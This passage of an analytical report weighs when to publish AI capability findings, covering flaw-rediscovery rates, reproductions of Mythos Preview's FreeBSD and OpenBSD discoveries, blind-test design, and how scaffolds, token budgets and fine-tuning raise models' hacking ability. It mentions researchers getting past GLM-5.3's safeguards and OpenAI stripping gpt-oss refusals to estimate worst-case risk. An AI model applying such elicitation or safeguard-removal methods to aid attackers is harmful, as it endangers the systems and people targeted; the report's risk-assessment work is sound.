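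A later case comes closer to the danger Bachmeyer described. Lbath and colleagues report that three parties found the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used for websites, within six weeks in October 2026, and that attempts to exploit it began before the embargo ended.

### Working out the probabilities

A rate measured over one period can be converted to another if the chance of rediscovery stays the same from day to day. If r is the chance over T days, the chance over t days is

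1 − (1 − r)^(t/T)

At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days is about 1.4%, which makes a 90-day embargo look safe. If others instead rediscover a third of flaws every 90 days, the chance within a year is about 81%.

The second calculation assumes that Bagnall's figure of a third of Samba's flaws applies to 90 days, a common embargo length, but he gave no period. If the third refers to a year, the chance within 90 days is about 10%. If it refers to a month, the chance within a year is over 99%. The figure also comes from one maintainer's impression of one project. It shows that rediscovery is now common at Samba, but a holder cannot use it to predict when others will find a particular flaw.

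The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful. For both Chrome and Android, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of a year's rediscoveries came within the first month. RAND's own 90-day figure, 0.87%, is lower than the 1.4% that the conversion gives. An average rate describes neither easy nor hard flaws well, because easy ones are rediscovered quickly and hard ones may take years. If a finding has stayed private for six months while many people have been looking, it is probably hard to find, and its chance of rediscovery in the next month is lower than it was in the first.

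A holder can also estimate the chance of rediscovery from the number of groups searching. Suppose fifty independent groups each have a 2% chance of reaching a finding this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, so a small chance per group gives little protection when enough groups are trying. But P₀ in the formula concerns harmful actors, and most of the fifty groups may be honest. If only five are malicious, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them succeeds and about a 60% chance that at least one honest group does. The honest groups may publish the finding, or they may warn the people who can fix the problem.

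### What happens when searchers share a tool

The calculation for fifty groups assumes that their searches are independent. This assumption fails when groups use the same model, because if the model can find something for one group, it can often find it for the others.

Suppose one flaw in ten is easy for the model to spot, so that each group has a 20% chance of finding it, and no group ever finds the other nine. Each group's chance of finding a given flaw is still 2% on average, but the chance that at least one of the fifty groups finds it falls from 64% to 10%, because nine flaws in ten are never found.

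Someone who holds a finding knows that one group has already made it. If the groups were independent, this would not change the estimate for the other 49, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds would be about 63%. If the groups share a model, the first success shows that the flaw is one of the easy ones, and the chance that at least one other group finds it is almost 100%. These figures illustrate the maintainers' argument that the more a discovery owes to a tool everyone has, the more strongly it suggests that others will make it too.

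The example exaggerates, since real models find some things only occasionally, and some groups search in ways that others would not think of. A holder can test this by giving colleagues who have not seen the finding the same model and a general goal, and counting how many reach the finding. If most of them do, outsiders probably will too. If none do, outsiders still might. Suppose each colleague and each outside group independently has a 5% chance. There is then about a 60% chance that ten colleagues would all fail, and a 92% chance that at least one of fifty outside groups would succeed.

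Duplicate reports also leave out the people who matter most, criminals and intelligence services, because they don't send their discoveries to maintainers. A count of duplicates therefore shows how often honest people find the same flaws. It is a reasonable guide to how often attackers find those flaws if they use the same models in similar ways. It is too high if attackers look elsewhere or have not adopted the tools, and too low if they search harder than the volunteers. Duplicates can also make discoveries look more independent than they are, because researchers read each other's work and tend to search where others have just succeeded.

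### Evidence about attackers

If attackers were widely finding the same flaws with the same models, more attacks should begin before a flaw becomes public, or very soon afterwards. Lbath and colleagues looked for such a change in ten years of public records and found none. They used the catalogue of flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knows attackers have used. Among flaws listed within 90 days of their public record, the median time to listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, between 24% and 30% of entries were in the catalogue on or before the day the flaw became public, with no trend. Public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the record in 2026, compared with one to two days in earlier years.

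The finding is limited by its source, because attacks that never reach the catalogue cannot affect its median. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy systems that VulnCheck, a security company, set up to look like medical-records servers. Attackers began using five newly published flaws against them within 24 hours of the flaws getting their public numbers on 8 November. CISA had listed none of the five when Baines wrote on 4 December. Lbath and colleagues left open whether defenders may be keeping up, or whether attackers may not yet be using these models at scale or in ways that appear in the catalogues.

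VulnCheck also counted attacks on flaws that AI had helped to find. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 attackers used 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. With only 14 cases the true rate could easily be 1% or 2%, but there is no sign that attackers are especially drawn to flaws that AI helped to find. These are early figures, since Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April and similar programmes from Microsoft and OpenAI followed in May.

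The same company found that the average time from publication to attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Lbath and colleagues reported steady medians, but they looked only at flaws listed within 90 days. The average over all flaws can fall while those medians hold steady if attackers are getting to the slow cases sooner but the quick cases no faster.

Most of these figures are little help in estimating P₀. The 1.3% rate covers flaws that somebody had already reported, and the time to attack is counted from disclosure, so both measure what attackers do with published information. The share of flaws attacked on or before the day of publication, which has not risen, is closer to what a holder wants to know, because those attackers did not learn of the flaw from the announcement.

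*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares large American companies that got early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing mainly with Chinese companies that could not get it. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. The share that attackers used within a month fell by about two thirds, mostly because a smaller share were already under attack when disclosed. The number that attackers used did not change, so the share fell largely because the total grew. Attackers had mostly not found or did not want the extra flaws, which suggests little overlap between the flaws attackers find and those found by a model they could not use. The overlap might be much greater if attackers had the same model.

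Some evidence points the other way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that exploitation has increased by almost 100%. But Lbath and colleagues found 2.3 times as many public records of flaws from January to October 2026 as from the same months of 2025. If the two counts cover similar periods, attacks have grown at roughly the same rate as flaws, and the chance that attackers use any particular flaw has hardly changed.

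Duplicate findings among honest finders should therefore raise a holder's estimate of P₀, but not to certainty. There is strong evidence that people who report their findings often rediscover the same things, but the evidence that attackers do too is still weak.

### From software flaws to capability findings

The formula applies unchanged to capability findings. The effect of shared tools also applies and is probably stronger, because outsiders studying a public model are all querying the same model that the finding describes. P₀ may already be close to P₁ for the headline, which is usually the easiest part to rediscover.

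The measured rates don't transfer, because they count people finding the same flaw, while someone who wants to do harm usually needs only something equally good. Ablon and Bogart recognised this problem for software. A low rate of rediscovery may mean that flaws are very hard to find, or that there are so many that two searchers rarely find the same one. In the second case, attackers do well without ever finding the flaw the holder is hiding. A copycat likewise needs only one working recipe, so P₀ should be the chance of finding any working recipe, not specifically the testers'.

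Software flaws and dangerous AI capabilities differ most in what defenders can do about them. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that publishing software flaws often helps security because a supplier can usually write a fix in weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers often install it automatically. An embargo therefore has to last only until the fix is out, and only the chance of rediscovery in those few weeks or months matters.

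A capability has no fix of that kind once the model's weights are public, because nobody can take back the copies. For a model behind an API, the developer can strengthen the safeguards centrally, which is the nearest thing to a patch. D therefore has a real value, but only the developer needs the details to achieve it. Users may still get past the new safeguards, whereas a corrected line of code no longer contains the flaw.

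When the model itself can't be changed, defenders have to protect whatever it could be used against. Shevlane and Dafoe expect this to be easiest for digital targets and much harder for physical and social ones. Their example is a gang that used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. The gang exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which no software update can remove. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good for security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

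They were writing mainly about new methods and models, which few people outside the research community could have produced. A capability finding about a public model is easier to reach independently, so P₀ is higher and secrecy is less useful than in the cases they had in mind. But their point about defence still holds, and it also lowers the benefit of publishing. For a finding about an open-weight model that helps with a harm nobody can guard against, both halves of the formula may be small, and the decision depends on the few actors for whom P₁ and P₀ still differ greatly.

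Time also matters more for model capabilities than for software flaws. If a finding has a one-in-three chance of being rediscovered every 90 days, the chance that somebody has rediscovered it after two years is about 96%. This makes little difference for a software flaw, since the fix will have come out long before then. For a capability in a downloadable model, withholding the finding only delays when others learn of it, so whoever withholds it should be able to name something that defenders will have done by then.

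## Judging how much it helps to be told where to look

People who could reach a finding on their own may still gain a lot from reading about it. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. He argues that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary "faces a vast search task" in working out which would serve him best, and anyone who points to a few potent ones does part of the search for him. If a country's public debate about defence dwells on viruses, for example, an enemy may conclude that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives. Evaluators run into this problem more than most people because their job is to find the worst thing a model can do.

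### What a headline adds when the model is public

Publishing a finding narrows the search. Before the biscuit testers' announcement, a copycat with a Wren account might have asked about factory photographs or lists of suppliers. After it, the copycat would start with the ingredient labels.

Publication also proves that the search can succeed, which may determine whether anyone tries. Suppose it costs a copycat £2,000 to bake Wren's suggestions, and a working recipe is worth £20,000. Someone who puts the chance of success at 5% expects to get back £1,000 and doesn't bother. After reading that Wren copied thirty-one biscuits out of forty, the same person might put the chance at 75% and expect £15,000, even though Wren is no better than before. Knowing that an answer exists also keeps people going when their first attempts fail.

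A headline may also attract people who would not otherwise have looked. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) describes an online group that reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, though one member said they only wanted to play with it.

The number of people a headline attracts is hard to measure, but testers can more easily measure how much it narrows the search by giving one group a hint, withholding it from another, and comparing the results. Several security companies did roughly this in April 2026, though they were arguing about a different question.

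### Testing other models on Mythos Preview's discoveries

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described some of the software flaws the model had found. The two most debated were a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, both free operating systems. The systems' developers had already fixed them. Anthropic said it was restricting access to the model because of its skill at finding such flaws. Sceptics answered that cheap public models could rediscover the same ones.

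The most widely quoted test is in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by Stanislav Fort, founder of AISLE, a company whose AI system finds and fixes software flaws. Fort gave eight small or cheap models the function (block of code) containing the FreeBSD flaw and told them what the function was for and which of its inputs came from the network. Each model got a single request and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens.

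The OpenBSD flaw is subtler, and this time the prompt included a hint about the kind of arithmetic to consider. Fort gave an A+ to GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model, which recovered the whole published explanation. Kimi K2 got an A−, and the other six models ranged from B+ down to F. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, got the F after calling the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios".

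A reader then pointed out that one of the eight models still reported a flaw when he gave it the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort ran the repaired version through seven of the models, most of them three times, and the answers were wrong in 13 of 19 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Three models wrongly reported a flaw in every run, so their reports of a flaw in the original function were no evidence that it had one.

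False alarms matter to anyone who doesn't already know which function is flawed. Suppose one function in a thousand has a serious flaw, and a model flags every flawed function and also 68% of the sound ones, the rate in Fort's runs. Checking all thousand would produce one true alarm and about 680 false ones. The false alarm rate may well be lower on ordinary code, because the sound functions in Fort's runs were repaired versions of flawed ones, and the two look very much alike. But a model that always finds the flaw when given the right function can still be useless for finding that function.

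Fort called his results an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous scan, and acknowledged that he had not shown that they could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish. Press coverage was less careful. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* said in its headline that small open models "hunt the same cybersecurity bugs", although Anthropic had already found the bugs used in Fort's test.

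### Taking the hint away

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, ran a comparison with less help in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Its researchers gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. Three were leading commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and the others were DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Each model had eight attempts at each file. The researchers then repeated the test with only the flawed function.

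No model gave a complete answer from a whole file in any of the 80 runs, and in 53 of them the model blamed a different part of the code. The models did far better when given only the function. Semgrep's text and tables give different results for DeepSeek, so it is safest to compare the other four models, which had 32 runs per test. On FreeBSD, the number of runs whose main finding explained how the flaw worked rose from 2 to 22. On OpenBSD, the number that named at least two of the flaw's three elements rose from 1 to at least 21. Even with the function alone, Gemini missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times, and DeepSeek listed all three elements in one answer but concluded that the code was safe.

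Semgrep's grading makes the gap look somewhat wider than it would be for a patient attacker. On the FreeBSD file, Claude Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven of eight runs, but only after naming the wrong one, and Semgrep gave it little credit. If any mention of the right function counts, the four models succeeded in 20 of their 64 whole-file runs. But someone who didn't know the answer would have had to work out which of the functions mentioned was the right one.

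In the formula for the value of secrecy, P₁ is the chance that someone who has read the finding can use it, and P₀ is the chance for someone who hasn't. Fort's first test roughly estimates P₁, and Semgrep's whole-file test is closer to P₀. The large gap between their results is how much publication would have raised the chance for someone using those models in that way.

Anthropic's cost figures also suggest that it helps to be told where to look. Its search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, while the run that found the flaw cost under $50. Somebody who already knew which run would work would pay only the smaller amount. Comparing the two figures overstates how much a hint saves, though, because finding any other serious flaw would also have made Anthropic's search worthwhile.

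### Whether a systematic search can replace the hint

Fort defends his method by arguing that a real search would give the model one function at a time anyway. If he is right, isolating the function is not much of a hint, because anyone can isolate every function in turn.

A third company's results support him in part. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, researchers gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 the right file and had each model divide it into chunks and examine them separately. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never did. In Semgrep's whole-file test, Opus 4.6 had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs. If the two methods were equally effective, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time, so dividing up the file probably provided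 much of the benefit of Semgrep's hint. Both models made only partial progress on two other flaws, one in FFmpeg, which handles video, and one in wolfSSL, an encryption library.

But searching every chunk also turns up any false alarms in them, and Vidoc did not report how many there were. Its FreeBSD file had 42 chunks.

In *System Over Model*, Fort tested his argument by building a simple scanner that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model, then has the model recheck each suspected flaw several times. Across six models, the scanner found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the file containing it, and wrongly flagged the repaired version in only 1 of 18. Fort also scanned the roughly 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. Hundreds of suspected flaws survived the review. With the help of his tools, he looked closely at the 30 or 40 with the highest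 scores, and some were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. The work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100.

Those new flaws are better evidence than any of the rediscoveries, because nobody could have given the models a hint about them. They show that cheap models can find real flaws without being told where to look. It is less clear whether cheap models would have found the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Fort knew which file to test and what a correct answer looked like, and he reported no success with the OpenBSD flaw.

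In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blogger clearbluejar then ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the flaw Mythos Preview had found. The blogger used two open-weight models that run on a single consumer graphics card. With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner reported 30 flaws as valid, none of them the known one. The blogger checked all 30 against the source code and found one real defect, unrelated to Mythos Preview's discovery. With GPT-OSS-20b, the known flaw was among 47 that the scanner marked as uncertain and dropped.

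The blogger then reran the right file. Gemma found the flaw in all seventeen new runs, and GPT-OSS-20b kept it in eleven of fourteen. The models could find it all along, and the first result was bad luck. But a searcher who didn't know that the flaw existed would have had no reason to rerun that file instead of the other 49. Knowing that the flaw existed therefore helped here, separately from any hint about where it was.

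| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The function, with hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Semgrep | The whole file | 2 of 32 runs | 1 of 32 runs |
| Semgrep | The function | 22 of 32 runs | at least 21 of 32 runs |
| Vidoc Security | The file, in chunks | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs |
| Fort, second test | The file, through a scanner | 13 of 18 runs | none reported |

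The Semgrep rows leave out DeepSeek and count only answers that explained most of the flaw. The other rows use looser standards, so the two groups aren't exactly comparable.

All of these testers had something to sell. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort later claimed that his company matches Mythos Preview at finding flaws, so he gains if people believe the model adds little. Vidoc sells security tools and concluded that companies need them. Semgrep advises customers to let conventional software pick out suspicious code before a model sees it, which suits its business, and clearbluejar teaches a course on this kind of work. These interests influenced which question each tester asked, but they don't account for the scores, several of which others can check from published prompts or code.

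Epoch AI, which had no product of this kind at stake, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) similarly reports that companies found the strongest models worked best alongside experienced researchers who could separate exploitable flaws from noise. If this is right, the hard part is knowing which suspected flaws are real, and a published finding gives the reader that knowledge.

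### How to run a blind test

Everyone who ran these tests knew the answer beforehand, and this affected which file they chose, what hints they gave, how they marked the answers and when they tried again. Semgrep's whole-file test was the strictest, but Semgrep had still chosen the right file out of thousands. Someone who wants to know whether outsiders will rediscover a capability finding needs a blind test, in which the searchers don't know what there is to find.

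The searchers should be people who have not seen the finding or discussed the model with anyone who has. Their skills should match those of the person the holder is worried about, since a team of specialists can't show what a novice would manage. Somebody outside the original team should write or check their instructions, because the wording can reveal the finding. For example, "See whether Wren could be used to hurt food companies" is a fair instruction, but "See what Wren can do with ingredient labels" already includes the finding.

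They should use the model as the public does, through an ordinary account with the safeguards on, or as a download if the weights are open. If any part of the finding is already public, they should use a version of the model trained before that part was published and turn off its web search. Otherwise the model may just repeat what it has read.

The holder should set a budget in money and working days before the test starts, and write it down. Without a limit, the test could continue until somebody succeeds, and a success after six months is much weaker evidence that the finding is easy to rediscover than a success after an afternoon. The holder should also record when each result arrived, because those times are the best available estimate of the rediscovery window.

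At the end, the searchers should submit a ranked list of everything they believe they have found and mark the items they would spend their own money on. Someone who knows the answer then grades the list, counting the wrong items as well as the right ones. If the dangerous capability is thirty-first on a list of forty and nobody could tell it from the rest, the searchers haven't really rediscovered it. A different but equally harmful result should count as a success, because it would serve a criminal just as well. The holder can also include a decoy, such as a weaker model without the capability. Searchers who report the same thing about both models are guessing, like the models that flagged the repaired FreeBSD function.

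With enough people, the holder can also measure what each part of the finding adds. One group gets only the general instruction, another gets the headline, and a third gets the headline and the method. Suppose pastry students with the general instruction take nine days to get a good recipe out of Wren, students with the headline take two days, and students who also have the testers' prompts take an hour. Publishing the headline would save a copycat about a week, and publishing the prompts as well would save about two more days. The holder can compare those times with how long the bakeries need to change their labels.

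Any searchers who succeed in the test will then know the finding, so the holder should choose people they would be willing to tell.

In the 1960s, the US government ran something close to a blind test on nuclear weapons, called the Nth Country Experiment. According to the National Security Archive (2025), the Livermore weapons laboratory asked two young physicists in 1964, and a third who joined later, to design a credible bomb from unclassified sources. They could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody gave anything away by "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". After about three person-years of work they had a design for a plutonium bomb, and they heard the laboratory's verdict only after their final briefing. One of them recalled being told that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". However, two Livermore reviewers thought that confidence in the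 size of the explosion was unwarranted, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012), a historian's reading of the declassified report, found no sign there that anyone except the physicists expected the design to work as planned. The team was also among the best-qualified quarter of new American physicists, and it had a large hint, because everyone had known since 1945 that a bomb was possible. The experiment therefore tested what able people could do once they knew that. Afterward, Livermore let staff say openly that the physicists had succeeded using only unclassified sources, but kept everything else secret.

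### Which headlines add the most

The more a headline narrows the search, the more it helps an attacker. Scanning costs for FreeBSD show roughly how much. Vidoc's scans cost less than $30 a file, so scanning all 35,000 files in the kernel the same way would cost up to about $1 million. An attacker who knew the flaw was in the group of 50 files that clearbluejar scanned would pay at most $1,500. Knowing the file would cut the cost to $30, and knowing the chunk would cut it to less than a dollar. The headline "FreeBSD has an old, serious flaw" would save an attacker nothing, because attackers already assume that about every operating system.

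Fort's sweep of the kernel cost so little that the computing saved by a hint about where to look would hardly matter. The hint would instead save an attacker the labour of sorting through hundreds of suspected flaws for the real ones.

The same scale works for capability findings. Developers release most major models with a system card, a document that reports test results, and many of these cards already include hacking scores. Epoch AI could assemble about fifteen hacking benchmarks from public sources, including reports by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A criminal learns nothing new from another announcement that the best models are good at hacking, so evaluators protect very little by withholding one.

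A headline that names a particular model helps more. When Anthropic's researchers reported how easily they had got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, they also told every reader which capable model was unlikely to refuse. A headline that also names a specific weakness, such as a kind of request that gets past the model's biology safeguards, helps even more, because it removes nearly all the searching and readers can try it the same day. If the model is behind an API, the developer may fix the weakness within days, so waiting until then to publish does little harm, but for an open-weight model there may be no fix to wait for.

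Small disclosures can also add up. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, a 2018 paper on biological research, argues that citing a hazard that is already public "may seem nearly harmless", but that each citation helps to make dangerous technical details accessible to everyone. This is a good argument against gathering scattered technical details in one place, because doing so saves the reader the search. It is a much weaker argument against repeating a general headline, because the first few announcements have already done whatever harm the headline can do.

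Conspicuous secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more effort into it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Testers who announce that they have found something in Wren too dangerous to describe let copycats know there is something worth finding, without giving the bakeries anything they can act on. If the details have to stay private, it is usually better to say nothing in public and warn the bakeries directly.

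### Whether attackers or defenders respond to publicity

Telling people where to look also helps defenders. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) advises researchers to consider how much new information would help both good and bad actors, and to disclose it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. Publishing a headline finding can meet this standard if there are many defenders who are willing to act but lack a reason to start.

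Events after the Mythos Preview announcement give this reply some support. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations and found them 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Publicity can't explain the whole increase, because companies in Project Glasswing also received the model itself, and the programme offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The FreeBSD tests are a clearer example of publicity's effect, since Fort and clearbluejar both turned to FreeBSD because of Anthropic's announcement and neither needed Mythos Preview. Fort found and reported two more defects in the same component as the famous flaw, and clearbluejar found another nearby that nobody had fixed.

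An attacker who read the same announcement could have looked in the same place and found the same defects, and nobody would know, because attackers don't publish their methods.

Direct evidence that publicity has drawn in attackers is rare. The best-documented case concerns anthrax. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes an April 1999 message about biological and chemical weapons in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of al-Qaeda's leaders, wrote that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were easy to make. Less than eighteen months earlier, the US defence secretary had held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington. But George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest to a Japanese cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in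 1995. The programme failed, and its first scientist never obtained a dangerous strain.

The evidence is thinner for AI. *AI in the underground*, a study of criminal forums by the security company Sophos, reports that advertisements for people who can put AI to criminal use have increased since January 2026, but that only a limited number of criminals have made generative AI part of their toolkits. The increase could be a response to published findings, to ordinary news about AI or to the products themselves. VulnCheck's figures also provide no evidence that publicity about AI discoveries steers attackers, who use flaws found with AI at about the same rate as other flaws.

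This is weak evidence of safety, since few people drawn in by a headline would say so. The case for withholding a finding is still much stronger when it rests on how much publication would shorten a search, which a blind test can measure, than when it rests on the fear that a general headline will recruit new criminals.

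## Protecting elicitation methods, scaffolds and test tasks

A copycat who has read that Wren can work out biscuit recipes still needs a way to get good ones out of it, which an account with the developer doesn't provide. One person may ask Wren a question, get a poor answer and give up, while another builds software that asks in a hundred ways and keeps the best reply. The value of hiding a method depends on how big the gap between their results is and how long it lasts.

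### How much the method changes the result

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025) measured how much an attacker with a small budget could improve the hacking ability of Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a small open-weight model. With an ordinary scaffold, the model solved 58% of 36 puzzles from a high school hacking competition in one attempt. The hypothetical attacker had eight hours on one powerful graphics processor, which costs less than $36, and no help from experts or stronger models. The attacker could let the model take more steps or try again, have it rewrite its own instructions after a failure, train it on its own successes, or have it redesign its scaffold. The best approach raised the success rate from 58% to over 80%, though part of that gain comes from counting a puzzle as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds.

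Repeated attempts work only against a target that the attacker can reset, such as a program copied to their own computer. They may get only one chance at a login page that locks the account after a few failures.

Sometimes spending more money on tokens is enough to reveal a capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the length of hacking tasks that models could finish 80% of the time. The length rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours for one recent model, and from about two hours to about fourteen for the best ones. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only in runs that used between 10 and 50 million tokens. A run under the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Someone who knows that the extra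 spending is worthwhile needs little skill to repeat a result like this.

Extra spending improves results on some tests much more than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far larger budgets than usual on seven tests. Ten times the usual budget added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. More than six hundred times the usual budget added 0.3 points on HealthBench, which tests medical advice. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports a similar split within computer security, where more money improved results on a hacking benchmark but made no meaningful difference on a defensive one.

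AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. McFadyen and colleagues' results fit that explanation. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, answering repeatedly raised the model's score by 25 points when the researchers told it whether each answer was right, and by only 9 when they didn't.

Scaffolds can matter as much as budgets. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, described in its 13 July newsletter how Eddie Zhang tested several tools on a flaw in phpIPAM, a web program for managing network addresses. The flaw was unpublished, so no model could have read about it. An autonomous hacking tool missed it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. Leading commercial models found it inconsistently. A model running on Zhang's own hardware found it every time, using 120 million tokens in all, because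 a simple scaffold made it read the code one file at a time. Almost every model spotted the flaw once it reached the right file.

The test changed both the model and the scaffold, so it can't show how much of the difference came from either. Zhang also knew what the tools were looking for, and the flaw was minor. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12194* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, rates its severity 2.3 out of 10. The better evidence is that the same scaffold then found a previously unknown flaw in another program, myVesta, within eight hours.

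SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* compares two ways of giving the same model a job. When the security company gave Gemma 4, a small open-weight model, one long prompt, the model lost track of its instructions and returned incomplete results. After SRLabs split the job into six small tasks, Gemma returned usable findings, including three real ones that much larger models had missed.

Differences of this kind can be larger than differences between models. In ProjectDiscovery's *Watching Agents Work*, a group of open models broke into 52 of 54 practice targets and a group of closed models broke into 48. The author, whose company sells security tools, declined to call the open models better because changes to the scaffold alone had moved the results by more than four targets.

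### OpenAI's estimate of the worst case

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated misuse by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued that a determined attacker would alter the model first, so they altered gpt-oss and tested it. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and at least $1 million worth of computing, who could not build such a model from scratch.

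They compared the altered model with OpenAI's o3 and three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In biology, it scored slightly above o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and below it on the others, and the two models scored about the same on outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. It was generally the strongest open model, but on most of the biology tests some other open model already scored close to the original gpt-oss. In hacking, no model, including o3, could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

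According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even this training did not raise the model to the "High" danger level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what outsiders could do in biology without advancing the frontier much.

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and web browsing. Neither helped in hacking, because the original model never refused the hacking tests and the browser rarely turned up anything useful. Training on 264 hacking challenges made little difference, and the other methods tested added at most four percentage points.

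That seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues, who got a large gain for $36. The starting points probably explain much of the difference. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools over many steps, and its remaining mistakes were mostly general, such as managing time badly. Wei and colleagues began with a weaker model and much easier puzzles.

| Source | Model | What changed | Effect |
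|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | Up to $36 of computing | 58% to over 80% of easy puzzles |
| AISI | One recent model | 2.5 to 50 million tokens | 40-minute to 4-hour hacking tasks |
| AISI | Best models | 2.5 to 50 million tokens | 2-hour to 14-hour hacking tasks |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Six models | Budget, on HealthBench | 0.3 points |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Six models | Budget, on FrontierMath | About 12 points |
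| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss | Methods besides the main hacking training | At most 4 points |

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might not have reached the worst case, because their scaffolds were basic and their training data was limited. They also didn't give the rival open models the same treatment, which understates those models' capabilities and makes gpt-oss look more dangerous.

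They published a general description of the training but did not release the trained model. They thought the benefits of openness outweighed the little help the description gave attackers. The trained model would have helped an attacker far more, because anyone who downloaded it would no longer need a skilled team and a million dollars.

### What a test set gives away

A set of test tasks can help an attacker even without any model's answers. The forty labels in the Wren test show which biscuits the testers consider worth copying, and the panel's marking scheme shows what makes a copy convincing. In a real test set, the choice of subjects reveals the threat model, the evaluators' account of who might do harm and how. If half the questions concern one step, readers learn that experts expect people to get stuck there. The answer key can also be dangerous. One of OpenAI's biology tests, for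 example, pairs questions about creating biological threats with detailed marking guides.

Evaluators also keep tests private to stop developers from training on them, as Maple and colleagues did with their jailbreak prompts. Evaluators must keep dangerous questions from the public but may be willing to show them to a developer's safety staff. If a question is harmless but measures skill well, they need to keep it from the developer in particular, and they can publish it when they retire the test. Dangerous questions must stay private even then, because they are still dangerous.

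SecureBio has published practices that address both problems. To keep its tests meaningful, it never shares one set of tasks with any outside body, and regularly checks whether models do suspiciously better on the tasks it has shared. Its tests contain canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that show up if the material leaks. It reports only overall scores, so that developers can't work on particular questions. It also forbids developers to train on any part of its tests and doesn't give them the solutions.

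SecureBio removes material from its reports if it falls within an established set of biology requests that models should refuse, or if advisers from universities, governments and civil society consider it hazardous. It then states whether the removals materially affect its conclusions. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't have results removed for being unflattering. Readers can therefore trust SecureBio's removals somewhat more than those a developer chooses for itself.

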